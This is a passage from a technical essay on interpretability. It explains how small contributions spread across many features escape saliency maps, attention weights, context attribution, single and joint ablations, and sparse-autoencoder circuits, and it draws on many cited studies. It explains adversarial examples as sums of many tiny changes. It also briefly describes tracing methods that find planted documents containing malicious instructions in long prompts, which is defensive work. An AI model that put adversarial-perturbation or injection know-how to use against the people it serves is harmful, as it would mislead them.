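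These failures can at least be detected, because the explanation would predict the model's outputs poorly. A soft threshold can produce an error that this check misses. SPEX and ProxySPEX measure accuracy on random masks that remove about half of the features. In the thousand-feature example, such masks leave 500 features, give or take 16, so the logit stays near 0, where the logistic curve is almost straight. A linear explanation that gives each feature about 0.0025 would predict these probabilities almost perfectly. But its scores would sum to about 2.5, while the probability rises by only 0.987 between the baseline and the actual input. Thies and colleagues instead sample evenly over the number of features kept, so their masks include nearly complete inputs.

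## Saliency maps and attention weights

SPEX and its successors need thousands of runs of a model to explain one output. Gradients and attention weights are available after a single run, and people usually view them as heat maps over a photograph or a paragraph. Small contributions spread evenly across many features can therefore be lost when the scores are drawn as well as when they are computed.

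### Gradients, and gradients times inputs

The simplest saliency map gives pixel i the gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the logit f changes as the pixel gets brighter. A gradient-times-input map multiplies that gradient by the pixel's value xᵢ. In a linear model, f = b + w₁x₁ + … + w_N x_N, the gradient map shows the weights wᵢ, and the gradient-times-input map shows the contributions wᵢxᵢ relative to a baseline of zero. A feature with weight 0.01 and value 1 contributes as much as one with weight 0.001 and value 10, but the first is ten times as bright on the gradient map.

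*SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) describes two drawbacks of multiplying the gradients by the input. If black is encoded as zero, the map can't highlight a black ball on a white background, even if the ball determined the classification. An edge in the photograph can also appear in the map when the gradients have no edge there.

Gradient maps of real image classifiers look like static. Smilkov and colleagues suggest that either pixels scattered across the image may matter to the decision, or the gradient may fluctuate so sharply between near-identical images that its value at any one of them means little. They favour the second explanation, and they average the maps of about 50 copies of the image, each with different random noise added. The averaged maps look cleaner, but the researchers had no ground truth to compare them with, so they judged them by eye. Judging by eye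 is a poor test for diffuse effects, because if a network did rely on scattered pixels, its correct map would look like static too.

### From scores to a picture

A standard display has 256 brightness levels. The simplest drawing method assigns level 255 to the largest score and scales the others in proportion. In the earlier case, one feature contributes 5 and 999 others share another 5. Each small score is a thousandth of the largest, which puts it at level 0.26. That rounds to black, so half of the effect is invisible.

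Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019) measured this loss on real images in *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*. They used integrated gradients to explain why a network labelled a photograph "fireboat". The simple display showed roughly the top 500 pixels, which held 7.7 percent of the total attribution. Across 63 images and three attribution methods, covering 80 percent of the attribution took around 150,000 of a million pixels. Neighbouring pixels often belong to the same object, so the network probably responded to far fewer than 150,000 separate things. But the display also hid whole objects. It highlighted the jets of water on the left of the photograph but not the jets on the right or the boat itself.

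Their remedy is clipping, which lowers every score above the 99th percentile to that percentile before rescaling. In the fireboat image, clipping raised the brightness of the faintest pixel needed to cover 75 percent of the attribution from about level 10, which looks black, to about level 50. On a retinal scan, a similar clipped map showed signs of disease that were not visible in the simple display, and both ophthalmologists who compared the two preferred the clipped map.

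However, clipping removes the differences among the top scores. With one large feature and 999 small ones, the 99th percentile is itself a small score, so every pixel comes out equally white and the feature responsible for half of the effect no longer stands out.

Some methods also clip low scores. *Negative Flux Aggregation to Estimate Feature Attributions* (2023) sets every score under the 80th percentile to the lower bound. Because this cutoff is relative, about a fifth of the pixels stay visible in any map, even one of pure noise. In the noisy version of the thousand-feature example, this step would hide 800 features that together contribute 8 of the 10 units. The 200 still visible would be those with the largest positive errors.

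Many maps also show absolute values. Smilkov and colleagues found that this gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, possibly because a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one produce gradients of opposite sign. But without signs, noise no longer cancels when the scores are added. In the noisy thousand-feature example, the absolute values sum to 17.9 on average, compared with 16.0 for pure noise. This difference is about 5 standard deviations, compared with about 16 standard deviations for the signed scores.

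Smoothing can recover a contribution spread thinly over many pixels because it pools neighbouring scores. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele arranged four photographs in a 2 × 2 grid and measured how much of the positive attribution for a class fell on the photograph of that class. Pixel-level gradient-based maps were so noisy that positive scores were nearly as common outside the correct photograph as inside it. The researchers then replaced each score with a weighted average over a window up to 257 pixels wide. In a network called VGG11, the positive scores were then concentrated in the correct photograph, which shows that the noisy maps already contained the information.

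However, smoothing did not systematically improve gradient times input in networks with batch normalisation, a step that centres activations around zero. Rao and colleagues think the centring randomises the signs of the individual contributions.

Smoothing can also make noise look like structure. Averaging independent noise over a wide window leaves blobs about as wide as the window, and rescaling the map by its maximum makes them look as bright as a real object. A sum of signed scores over a region chosen in advance, reported in logits, is harder to misread.

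### The linear account of adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model misclassify it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that such inputs exist because many tiny changes add up.

Suppose the logit is linear in the pixels. An attacker raises each pixel with a positive weight by ε and lowers each pixel with a negative weight by ε. Pixel i then adds ε|wᵢ| to the logit, and n pixels with an average weight magnitude of m add εmn. Each pixel changes by only ε however many there are, but the total effect grows in proportion to n.

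A colour image 224 pixels square has 150,528 values. If every weight has magnitude 0.01 and each value changes by ε = 1/255, a single brightness level, in the direction that raises the logit, each change adds about 0.00004 and the total is 5.9. This would move a logit from −3 to +2.9, and the corresponding probability from 0.05 to 0.95. Changes of the same size with random signs would mostly cancel and typically shift the logit by about 0.015.

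Saliency maps are almost useless here. The gradient of a linear model is its weight vector, so the gradient map is identical before and after the attack, even though the attack flips the classification. The gradient-times-input map changes, but by less than 1 percent at a mid-grey pixel. Subtracting one of these gradient-times-input maps from the other would reveal the attack, because the 150,528 differences are all positive and sum to 5.9. But this requires the original image, and anyone who had it would already know that the two images differ.

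Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For a logistic regression that tells 3s from 7s, the attack raised the error rate from 1.6 to 99 percent. A deeper network misclassified 89.4 percent of the altered digits. Both attacks used an ε of 0.25, which alters the digits visibly but leaves them legible. An ε of 0.007 was enough to change how GoogLeNet, a large image network, classified an ordinary photograph.

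The argument is sound for linear classifiers, and the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) presents it in that setting, but its extension to deep networks is contested. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) computes exactly where a network's output changes slope along a line between two inputs. The slope changed more often along lines towards adversarial examples than along lines in random directions, so the paper concludes that the linear account rests on a false assumption.

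The result rules out exact linearity, but a count of breaks doesn't show how much the slope changes at each one. A path with many slight bends can still be nearly straight. The attack uses only the gradient at the starting point, so its high success rate suggests that the sum of small linear effects is at least a useful guide, even if the true change is not purely additive.

### Saliency maps tested against a known answer

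To check whether a saliency map is right, researchers need to know what the network relies on. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) arranged this by making a known alteration to the images the only thing that predicted the label. They took photographs of two similar bird species and assigned the labels at random. Then they altered a region of every positive image by blurring it, changing its brightness or hue, or adding pixel noise or a watermark.

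Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks this way, and 70 reached a test accuracy above 95 percent, which is possible only by relying on the alteration. Nearly all of the attribution should therefore fall inside the region where the alteration could occur. They added up the absolute scores in that region and divided by the total for the image. This measure is fair to diffuse effects, because faint attribution spread evenly over only that region would still score 100 percent.

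None of the five methods came consistently close. SHAP did best, averaging 69 percent where the region covered 40 percent of the image, the same percentage a random map would have scored. Its performance depended heavily on the type of alteration. With watermarks, SHAP's share rose as the network became more accurate during training, as it should have. For the other combinations of method and alteration, the trend was mostly weak or noisy.

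Attribution maps may be good at finding watermarks because they highlight whatever is visually striking. In *Feature salience* (2026), Clark, Oliveira and colleagues trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. A watermark appeared on 80 percent of dog images and 20 percent of cat images, on half of each, or on none. The first group of networks clearly used the watermark, because their performance fell sharply on test images where it no longer predicted the animal. Yet five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in all three groups. Its presence in the test image explained more than 45 percent of the variance in the importance assigned to that region, whereas the training condition explained at most 3 percent. Clark and colleagues used the absolute values of the attribution scores, and signed scores might have separated the groups better.

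An influence without sharp edges should then be hard to see, and Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) found this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks to rely on a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background. Four gradient-based methods highlighted the tag but were poor at showing that a network relied on the blur. The researchers also asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers for deployment on a scale from 1 to 5. For classifiers that relied on such a shortcut, the median rating was 4 without any explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps. It was still 3 when participants were warned about possible shortcuts.

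Another common check deletes the highlighted region and measures how far the output falls. Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, applied it to a detector of AI-generated photographs, where the evidence is a statistical pattern over the whole frame. Of 17 kinds of map, 12 beat a random map on photographs with a local AI edit, but only 8 did on fully generated ones. If the evidence were spread perfectly evenly, deleting any region of a given size would have the same effect, so even a correct map could not beat a random one. Some of the gap may still reflect bad maps, though Kuturin and colleagues caution that failing the test doesn't prove a map is uninformative.

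### What an attention weight measures

For text, the most convenient scores are the attention weights inside the model. An attention head gives each token i that it can read a match score sᵢ, and converts the scores into weights:

αᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(sₙ))

It then outputs α₁v₁ + … + αₙvₙ, where vᵢ is the token's value vector, the information the head copies from that position.

Attention weights sum to one, so their average over n tokens is 1/n, which shrinks as the context grows. Suppose one token's match score is 5 higher than the others, which are all equal. The table shows that token's weight at different context lengths.

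| Tokens in context | Weight of the best-matching token | Average weight |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.001 |
| 100,000 | 0.0015 | 0.00001 |

The match is equally good in every row, but a fixed cutoff of, say, 0.05 would keep the token in the first two contexts and drop it in the third. Small weights can also add up to a large effect. If a thousand tokens each have a weight of 0.001 and the same value vector, the head's output is the same as if one such token had a weight of 1.

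A token's contribution to the logit also depends on its value vector, not just its attention weight. If the final normalisation is held fixed, as in direct logit attribution, token i adds αᵢ(vᵢ · u) to the logit through this head, where αᵢ is the token's attention weight, vᵢ is its value vector, and u is the direction in which the head's output raises the logit. A token with weight 0.5 and vᵢ · u = 0.1 adds 0.05, while a token with weight 0.05 and vᵢ · u = 4 adds 0.2, four times as much. If vᵢ · u is negative, a large weight lowers the logit, and if it is zero, the weight has no direct effect.

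The first token in the context is an extreme case. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found that language models direct a large share of attention to the first few tokens, regardless of their meaning. The usual explanation is that a head's attention weights must sum to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. The value vectors there tend to be small, so the head adds little.

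Suppose the first token takes 0.9 of the attention weight and 999 others share the remaining 0.1 equally. On a heat map scaled to the maximum weight, each of the others has a colour level of 0.03 out of 255. Researchers often drop the first token and rescale the rest to sum to one. This makes the pattern visible but multiplies each remaining weight by ten, so a head that was contributing almost nothing looks as active as any other.

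In a model with many layers, the information at a position also stops coming only from its own token. The Bau Lab's *Week 7* course notes explain that attention and the residual stream mix information from different tokens at each layer, so a head in a late layer that attends to one position may be reading information that came from another. Attention rollout, which the notes also cover, multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers to trace weight back to the input, but it still leaves out the value vectors.

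### The 2019 dispute over attention as explanation

In 2019, researchers began to argue publicly about whether attention weights explain a prediction. The models they studied were mostly recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and then use one attention layer to combine the results. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with gradients and with the effect of leaving out each word, and found that the resulting word rankings often correlated weakly. They also shuffled the attention weights of trained models and searched for weights as different as possible from the originals. In many cases the prediction hardly changed. They argued that if very different weights give the same prediction, the original weights can't be the reason for it.

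Serrano and Smith, in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set attention weights to zero and rescaled the rest. Removing the largest weight rarely changed the model's decision. When they removed weights from the largest down, they often had to remove a large share before the decision flipped. Rankings that also used gradients usually needed fewer removals, so the high number was partly due to the attention ranking. But a diffuse effect or redundancy would also make a decision survive many removals. Even with a perfect ranking, one would have to remove half of a thousand equal contributions before the logit changed sign.

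In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. So they trained whole models to make similar predictions with different attention. This worked, but the attention could vary less than the earlier search had suggested. They also gave the original weights to a simpler model that processed each word separately. That model did better with the original weights than with those from the models trained to have different attention, so the original weights carried information about which words matter.

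In another test, directly relevant to diffuse effects, they fixed every attention weight at 1/n and retrained the model. Accuracy barely fell on some datasets. Attention weights can't explain much about the model's behaviour there, since it does nearly as well when every word gets the same weight.

Both sides had to rely on indirect criteria because nobody knew which words the models used. Zhou and colleagues solved this problem with a method they had used on images. They gave 12,000 beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. Because the labels were otherwise random, the network must have used the articles to reach its accuracy of over 97 percent. Articles made up 7.9 percent of the words and received 8.6 percent of the attention. Their average share of attention over 11 training runs was 10.3 percent.

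The attention weights are close to uninformative here because any single article, such as "the", reveals the label. This is redundancy, not a sum of small effects. The recurrent network had also passed information between neighbouring words before the attention layer, so the model may have read "the" through its weight on the next word. A heat map over words would be misleading in either case.

### Context attribution

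More recent methods estimate which parts of a long prompt, such as retrieved documents, led a language model to write a particular statement. *ContextCite*, by Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), does this by regression. It splits the context into sources, usually sentences, deletes a random subset of them, and computes the logit of the model's probability of producing its original response. After a few dozen such runs, it fits a linear model with one coefficient per source and uses the coefficients as attribution scores.

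With 32 runs and hundreds of sentences, ordinary regression has no unique solution. *ContextCite* uses the lasso, which penalises the total size of the coefficients and so sets most of them to zero. This works well if a response depends on a few sentences. As evidence that responses usually do, Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted the sources that, when removed individually, changed the response's probability by at least a factor of two, and typically found only a few. But that count would also be low for a diffuse effect, and would be zero in the thousand-feature example.

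Suppose the thousand features are sentences, each adding 0.01 to the logit of the response. Across random subsets, the correlation between the presence of any one sentence and the logit is 1/√1000, or about 0.03. With 32 runs, chance alone produces correlations of around 0.18, so the lasso would keep a handful of sentences more or less at random and score the rest zero. A regression with one coefficient, for the number of sentences kept, would recover the total effect from only a few runs.

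Newer methods use attention again, but not as an explanation by itself. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) uses each head's attention weights as inputs to a regression. The method deletes parts of the context in a set of training examples and learns how well each head's attention predicts the resulting changes. It can then score a new prompt without any deletions. Heads whose attention has little effect get small coefficients. A source's score adds up the attention to all its tokens, so many small weights within one document can still count. However, a single coefficient per head can't adjust for value vectors that differ from token to token.

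Work on very long contexts often aims to find a few planted documents, such as ones containing malicious instructions. *TracLLM* (2025) scores groups of passages, keeps the highest-scoring groups, splits them and repeats. *AttnTrace* (2025) scores each passage by averaging only its highest attention weights, so that the effect of a few crucial words in a long passage isn't diluted. Both methods are sensible when the cause is concentrated in a few places. If influence is spread evenly, though, the groups in *TracLLM* would tie and the search would discard most of the effect at each round, while *AttnTrace* would ignore the many small weights.

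The evaluations can have the same limitation. A standard measure, which *ContextCite* also uses, is how much the response's log-probability falls after removing the top one, three or five sources. In the concentrated case, removing the top five lowers it by about 4.0. In the diffuse case, removing any five sentences lowers it by 0.0003, so a perfect method and a random one get the same score. Tests with planted documents measure whether a method finds a few known influential documents, and include no case where the influence is spread across all the sources.

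*ContextCite* also reports a second measure, the linear datamodeling score, which can detect influence spread across many parts of the context. It uses the attribution scores to predict the outputs for new random subsets of the context, then compares the predicted and actual rankings of those outputs. In the thousand-sentence example, equal scores for every sentence would rank the subsets perfectly, and a list of five sentences would do little better than chance. Because the measure compares only rankings, it can't show whether the scores add up to the full effect. The random subsets would need to remove enough of the context for the output to vary measurably.

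## Ablating one part and ablating many

In the thousand-feature example, ablating any one feature alone lowers the probability by only 0.000067, and the thousand drops add up to about 7 percent of the full effect.

This happens because the output is saturated, so close to its upper limit that small changes in the logit hardly move it. After 500 removals the logit is 0, where the logistic curve is steepest, and removing one more feature lowers the probability by 0.0025, 37 times as much as the first removal did. A feature's measured effect on the probability therefore depends on how many others have already been removed, even though every feature contributes equally to the logit.

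Scoring the logit avoids the problem. But people often care about a decision, such as whether a classifier reports a tumour, and a decision is an extreme case of saturation. If the model reports a tumour whenever the logit is positive, removing any one feature doesn't change the report, and neither does removing any 499.

### Degrees of responsibility

The everyday test for a cause is whether the outcome would have happened without it. When a candidate wins a vote 11–0, no single vote passes this test, because the candidate would have won without it. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, remark that people then call the cause "diffuse". They define a voter's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other votes that would have to change before that voter's vote decided the outcome.

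In the 11–0 vote, five other voters would have to switch sides, making it 6–5, before a given voter's vote became decisive. Each voter's degree of responsibility is therefore 1/6. In a 1001–0 vote it is 1/501, and in a 5–4 vote each of the five winning voters has a degree of 1.

In the thousand-feature case, the decision is whether the logit is positive. Removing 499 features leaves the logit at 0.01, and removing one more brings it to 0, so k is 499 and each feature's degree of responsibility is 1/500. In the concentrated case, the large feature has a degree of 1 because the logit is −4 without it. The 999 small features have a degree of 0 because no combination of removals makes any of them decisive. When either of two redundant features is enough to produce the outcome, each has a degree of 1/2.

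These degrees measure how far each feature is from being decisive. They don't divide up the outcome as the Shapley values of a majority vote do, because the thousand degrees of 1/500 sum to 2 rather than 1. They also depend on the threshold. If the decision were whether the probability exceeds 0.99, removing 40 other features would be enough to make a feature decisive, and each feature's degree would rise to 1/41. Finding k, the number of other features to remove, is easy here because the features are equal. In a real model, it would usually require searching through combinations of parts.

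### Ablating from an intact run and restoring into a corrupted one

Most circuit searches use noising. Researchers start from an intact run of the model, replace one value at a time with its value from a corrupted run, and measure the drop in performance. The corrupted run uses a prompt altered to change the right answer. In denoising, they start from the corrupted run, restore one intact value at a time, and measure the recovery.

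The two procedures can find different parts. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain why using three kinds of gate. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs at least one, and an ADDER gate sums them. They built each gate into a toy transformer with two attention heads. Both heads output 1, except in the ADDER, where the second outputs 1.5. Corrupting a head sets its output to zero.

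| Gate | Output with both heads | Change when one head is ablated | Change when one head is restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | −1 or −1.5 | +1 or +1.5 |

Ablation therefore finds AND gates and misses OR gates, restoration does the reverse, and both find ADDER gates. Some searches do a little better because they make each removal permanent before testing the next part. If two heads form an OR gate, removing the first changes nothing, so the search discards it. The second head is then indispensable, so the search keeps it. Which head it keeps depends only on the order of testing. Gradient scores miss both heads because each score is computed with the other head in place.

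Chen and colleagues ran both procedures on GPT-2 small, using the task of choosing between two names, and sorted the edges by which procedure found them. OR gates mostly joined parts with the same function, which suggests that the parts act as backups for each other. AND gates joined parts with different functions. ADDER gates contributed the most to the output.

A diffuse effect is one large ADDER gate, so it ought to be the easy case. But the proof that both procedures find ADDER gates assumes that each input makes a noticeable difference, and a search has to define "noticeable" with a cutoff. ACDC, one of the searches Chen and colleagues tested, permanently removes an edge if doing so raises the KL divergence by less than the cutoff. (The KL divergence measures how far the circuit's output probabilities are from the full model's.)

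In the thousand-feature example, the first removal raises the divergence by about 0.0000003. Later removals raise it by more, but always by less than 0.01. With a cutoff of 0.01, ACDC would therefore delete all thousand features, and the divergence would reach 4.9. With a cutoff of 0.001, it would delete about 290 features and keep the other 710, and which ones it kept would depend on the order of testing. Restoration gives the same numbers because the logistic curve is symmetrical.

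A feature that is one of many small contributors can fail both tests, and the method then assigns it to no gate. A feature close to the cutoff may pass only one test and be mislabelled as part of an AND or OR gate. Chen and colleagues found that this mislabelling grows when one procedure keeps many more edges than the other, so they kept the two circuits the same size. Their result that ADDER gates contribute the most covers only terms large enough for the search to keep.

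### Self-repair

Ablating a part can also have little effect because later parts of the model compensate for the loss, which is called self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured it in a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts, then compared the fall in the logit with the layer's direct contribution. When they ablated a middle layer, changes in later layers made up for about 70 percent of the loss. Part of this compensation came from another attention layer, which contributed more. The rest came from late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the model's leading answer and lowered it less when support for that answer weakened.

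Single attention heads behave less regularly. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated them one at a time on a million tokens of ordinary text. If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, they count the other 0.3 as self-repair. Self-repair varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution, so that the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda doubted that a single mechanism caused it.

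They attributed perhaps 30 percent of the self-repair to the final normalisation step. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so dividing by its size amplifies everything that remains. If this increases the remaining contributions by 2 percent, a logit of 15 rises by 0.3. That is small compared with the contribution of a large head, but it equals the combined contribution of thirty features in the thousand-feature example.

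*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that much of what looks like repair is already there before the damage. The researchers asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict. The researchers moved these neurons' activations in steps from the value on a true statement to the value on a matching false one, or the reverse, instead of deleting the neurons. At each step they measured the contributions of 81 downstream directions.

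Of these directions, 68 responded reliably and roughly in proportion to the change. Lines fitted to three of the steps predicted the results at intermediate steps, with a median error of at most 9 percent of each direction's range. Most of the 68 were counterweights, which push harder against the verdict when the main neurons push harder for it. Deleting the main neurons reduces this opposition, so the counterweights appear to compensate for the loss. The proportionality broke down when the researchers pushed the activations far beyond their natural range. The researchers also chose directions that were linked to words about truth and falsity, so the share of counterweights may not be typical.

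Opposition of this kind seems to be common in ordinary runs. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to write a vector that partly opposes the previous layer's. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' vectors was about −0.2, so if the two vectors have equal length, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. GPT-2 has backup heads but doesn't show this pattern, so cancellation between neighbouring layers can't explain all self-repair.

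The best-known backup heads are in GPT-2 small's circuit for choosing between two names. Three "name mover" heads write the right name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the logit difference between the names by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight other heads take over. Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the total from removing each one separately. Saturating probabilities can't explain this, because the damage is measured in logits.

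A backup that seems dormant could still be a counterweight. Suppose a main head contributes x, which is 1 in the intact run, and a second head contributes 0.7 − 0.7x. In the intact run the second head contributes 0, so removing it changes nothing. Removing the main head lowers the total by only 0.3, because the second head then contributes 0.7. Removing both lowers it by the full 1. The second head follows the same linear rule in every case. Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test in the GPT-2 circuit responded in this proportional way, and all seven were counterweights.

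McGrath and colleagues ask which part should get the credit when a backup exists, and suggest that formal theories of causation might help. In a similar case from Chockler and Halpern, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. Billy's degree of responsibility is 0, and Suzy's is only 1/2 because his rock would have broken the bottle if hers hadn't. By analogy, a truly dormant backup gets no responsibility for the intact model's output, and the main head gets only half.

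Ablating a single part can have little effect either because of self-repair or because the behaviour is spread across many small contributions. We can distinguish the two by comparing the part's direct contribution with the effect of ablating it. With self-repair, the ablation effect is much smaller than the direct contribution, which is large, because other parts' contributions change when the part is removed. If the behaviour is purely diffuse, the other contributions stay the same, so the ablation effect equals the part's small direct contribution.

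The two can also occur together. If compensation always cancels 70 percent of what the thousand features write, removing one feature lowers the logit by 0.003 and removing all of them lowers it by 3. The effects of the single ablations still add up to the effect of the joint one, but not to the direct contributions, which sum to 10. If compensation has a limit, later removals lower the logit more than the first, and the single effects no longer add up to the joint one. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) gives some evidence of a limit. It removes ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, one by one from the small model Pythia-410M. Part of the compensation came from reduced suppression by heads that normally suppress the token the model is about to predict. By the tenth removal, this suppression had almost disappeared, so reducing it further could compensate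 for little more.

### Ablating many parts at once

Ablating parts together reveals effects that single ablations miss because of saturation, redundancy or self-repair, but it is hard to choose which parts to remove. A thousand features have 2^1000 subsets, or about 10^301. Restricting the search to sets of 20 still leaves about 3 × 10^41. In the thousand-feature example, these sets all have the same tiny effect, so even testing every one would not find a set with a large effect.

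Starting from parts already known to matter can narrow the search. Gong and colleagues remove a known set, such as the three name movers, and measure how much more each other head then matters. This takes only two ablation runs per head. Their ranking placed a documented backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact model. Gong and colleagues also prove that no score based on one part's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model can always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant part.

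The gain depended on removing the right set first. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the method ranked the backups worse than chance. The method also measures interactions, and a sum of many small independent contributions has none, so every feature in the thousand-feature example would score exactly zero.

Removing many parts also pushes the model into states it never reaches in normal use. Ablation shifts the activations that later layers receive rather than removing a part from the computation, as *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) points out. Those layers may respond in ways unrelated to the part's normal role. If each removal moves the residual stream by one unit, removing 100 parts moves it by 10 units if the directions are unrelated and by 100 units if they agree. A collapse after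 a large joint ablation may therefore show only that the model can't handle the resulting activations. Removing random sets of the same size is a useful comparison, though if every part contributed equally, the random sets would do just as much damage.

### Regression on random ablations

Shah and colleagues' method, COAR, uses random ablations to score every component of a model. It removes a random 5 or 10 percent of the components, records the output, and repeats this many times. It then fits a linear regression with one coefficient per component. Context attribution by regression does the same with sentences in a prompt, but adds a penalty that sets small coefficients to zero. COAR has no such penalty, which is an advantage for diffuse effects.

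Estimating the coefficients takes many ablations. Shah and colleagues used 50,000 random ablations for a small image classifier with 2,306 components and 200,000 for a vision transformer with 82,944. They defined the output as the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class, and tested the coefficients by predicting the outputs for new random subsets. In all three of their image-classification experiments, these predictions correlated more strongly with the true outputs than predictions from single ablations or gradients did. The linear formula's success is evidence that components combine largely additively, at least when most of the model is intact.

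Random ablation also gives redundant parts some credit. Suppose either of two components alone can raise the output from 0 to 10. When each run removes a random 10 percent of the components, each one's partner is missing in about a tenth of runs, and in those runs removing the component lowers the output by 10. Its average effect, and so its coefficient, is about 1.

However, COAR removes the same number of components in every run, which is a problem when effects are diffuse. Removing any 100 of the thousand features gives a logit of exactly 4. A regression with a constant of 4 and coefficients of zero would fit these runs perfectly, and so would one with the correct coefficients of 0.01. More generally, such runs determine only the differences between coefficients, because adding the same amount to every coefficient and adjusting the constant leaves every prediction unchanged.

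The evaluation has the same gap because it compares subsets of equal size, and correlation ignores any error that affects them all equally. Varying the number of components removed would fix this. Including just the intact run, with its logit of 5, would show that the hundred missing features contribute 1 in total.

### Adversarially chosen ablations

Random removals can also miss combinations that matter. If five components are redundant and each run removes a random 10 percent of the model, only about one run in 10,000 removes all four of the components that could stand in for the fifth. An optimiser can search for such combinations directly.

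*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses such a search in a method called parameter decomposition, which expresses each of a model's weight matrices as a sum of matrices called subcomponents. Each subcomponent reads one direction from its input and writes one direction to its output. A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is at each token, from 0 to 1. Training pushes these estimates down so that a few subcomponents account for each prediction.

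A score of 0 is supposed to mean that the subcomponent is dispensable. Removing all the dispensable subcomponents together and checking that the output stays the same is not enough to confirm this. Two subcomponents with effects of +5 and −5 would pass this test because their effects cancel, although removing either one alone would change the output. Bushnaq and colleagues describe an even worse case, where a decomposition has one component for every training input, built only to reproduce the model's output on that input, and all the others are marked as dispensable. Such a decomposition could pass the test without describing anything the model does.

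They therefore require that removing any combination of dispensable subcomponents, wholly or partly, leaves the output unchanged. Nobody can check every combination, so training removes random amounts of each in some samples and, in others, uses gradient ascent to find the amounts that damage the output most. In earlier attempts that trained only on random removals, an optimiser could still find combinations that did much more damage than random ones.

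Applied to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, the method produced about 10,000 subcomponents in active use, of which an average of 205 mattered at any one token. Randomly removing the rest raised the model's loss only from 2.71 to 2.84. Adversarial removal did far more damage. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of optimisation and 40 after 320 steps, by which point the output had little to do with the original. Many of the subcomponents that looked dispensable could be removed safely in most combinations, but not in all.

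One possible reason is that each part contributes very little. Suppose 10,000 dispensable parts each change a logit by 0.01, half raising it and half lowering it. Removing all of them leaves the logit unchanged, and removing a random half typically shifts it by about 0.5. An adversary that removes only the 5,000 parts that lower the logit raises it by 50. Small pixel changes in an adversarial image add up in the same way.

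Bushnaq and colleagues don't want to count every such part as important. Models probably contain many inactive circuits that add a little random interference, and an adversary that could choose a new combination for each input could always exploit this interference. The researchers therefore make the adversary use the same combination for every text in a batch. Interference that changes sign between texts should then mostly cancel, while the effects of parts that push the same way on many texts still add up. This should make the test better at finding a consistent diffuse influence, although they designed the test to expose flaws in the decomposition. They say they don't know how much robustness to demand.

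In the thousand-feature example, every feature pushes the logit in the same direction, so the ordinary test works without an adversary. If the decomposition marked all of them as dispensable, removing them together would lower the logit by 10, and the test would catch the mistake. The adversary is useful when the small contributions have opposite signs and cancel one another. Even then, it finds a damaging combination without showing what its parts have in common.

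## Circuits built from sparse autoencoder features

A single neuron or attention head often responds to several unrelated things, which makes circuits built from them hard to interpret. Many researchers therefore build circuits from the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which tend to have clearer meanings. Small contributions can drop out at every step. The SAE represents each activation with only a few features and leaves the rest of the activation in its error term, an algorithm then prunes the graph, and a person labels some of what remains.

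### Selecting the active features

An SAE rewrites an activation vector x as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

where vᵢ is a learned direction, fᵢ is the activation of feature i, b is a constant vector and ε is the error term. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained SAEs of this kind on every layer of Pythia-70M, a small open language model. Their training minimised the squared length of ε plus a penalty proportional to the feature activations.

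The penalty sets the activations of weak features to zero. Suppose the directions are at right angles and x has a component of strength a along one of them. The best activation f for that feature minimises (a − f)² + λf, where λ sets the size of the penalty. This gives f = a − λ/2, or zero if a is below λ/2. With λ = 0.1, every feature weaker than 0.05 gets an activation of zero, however many such features there are.

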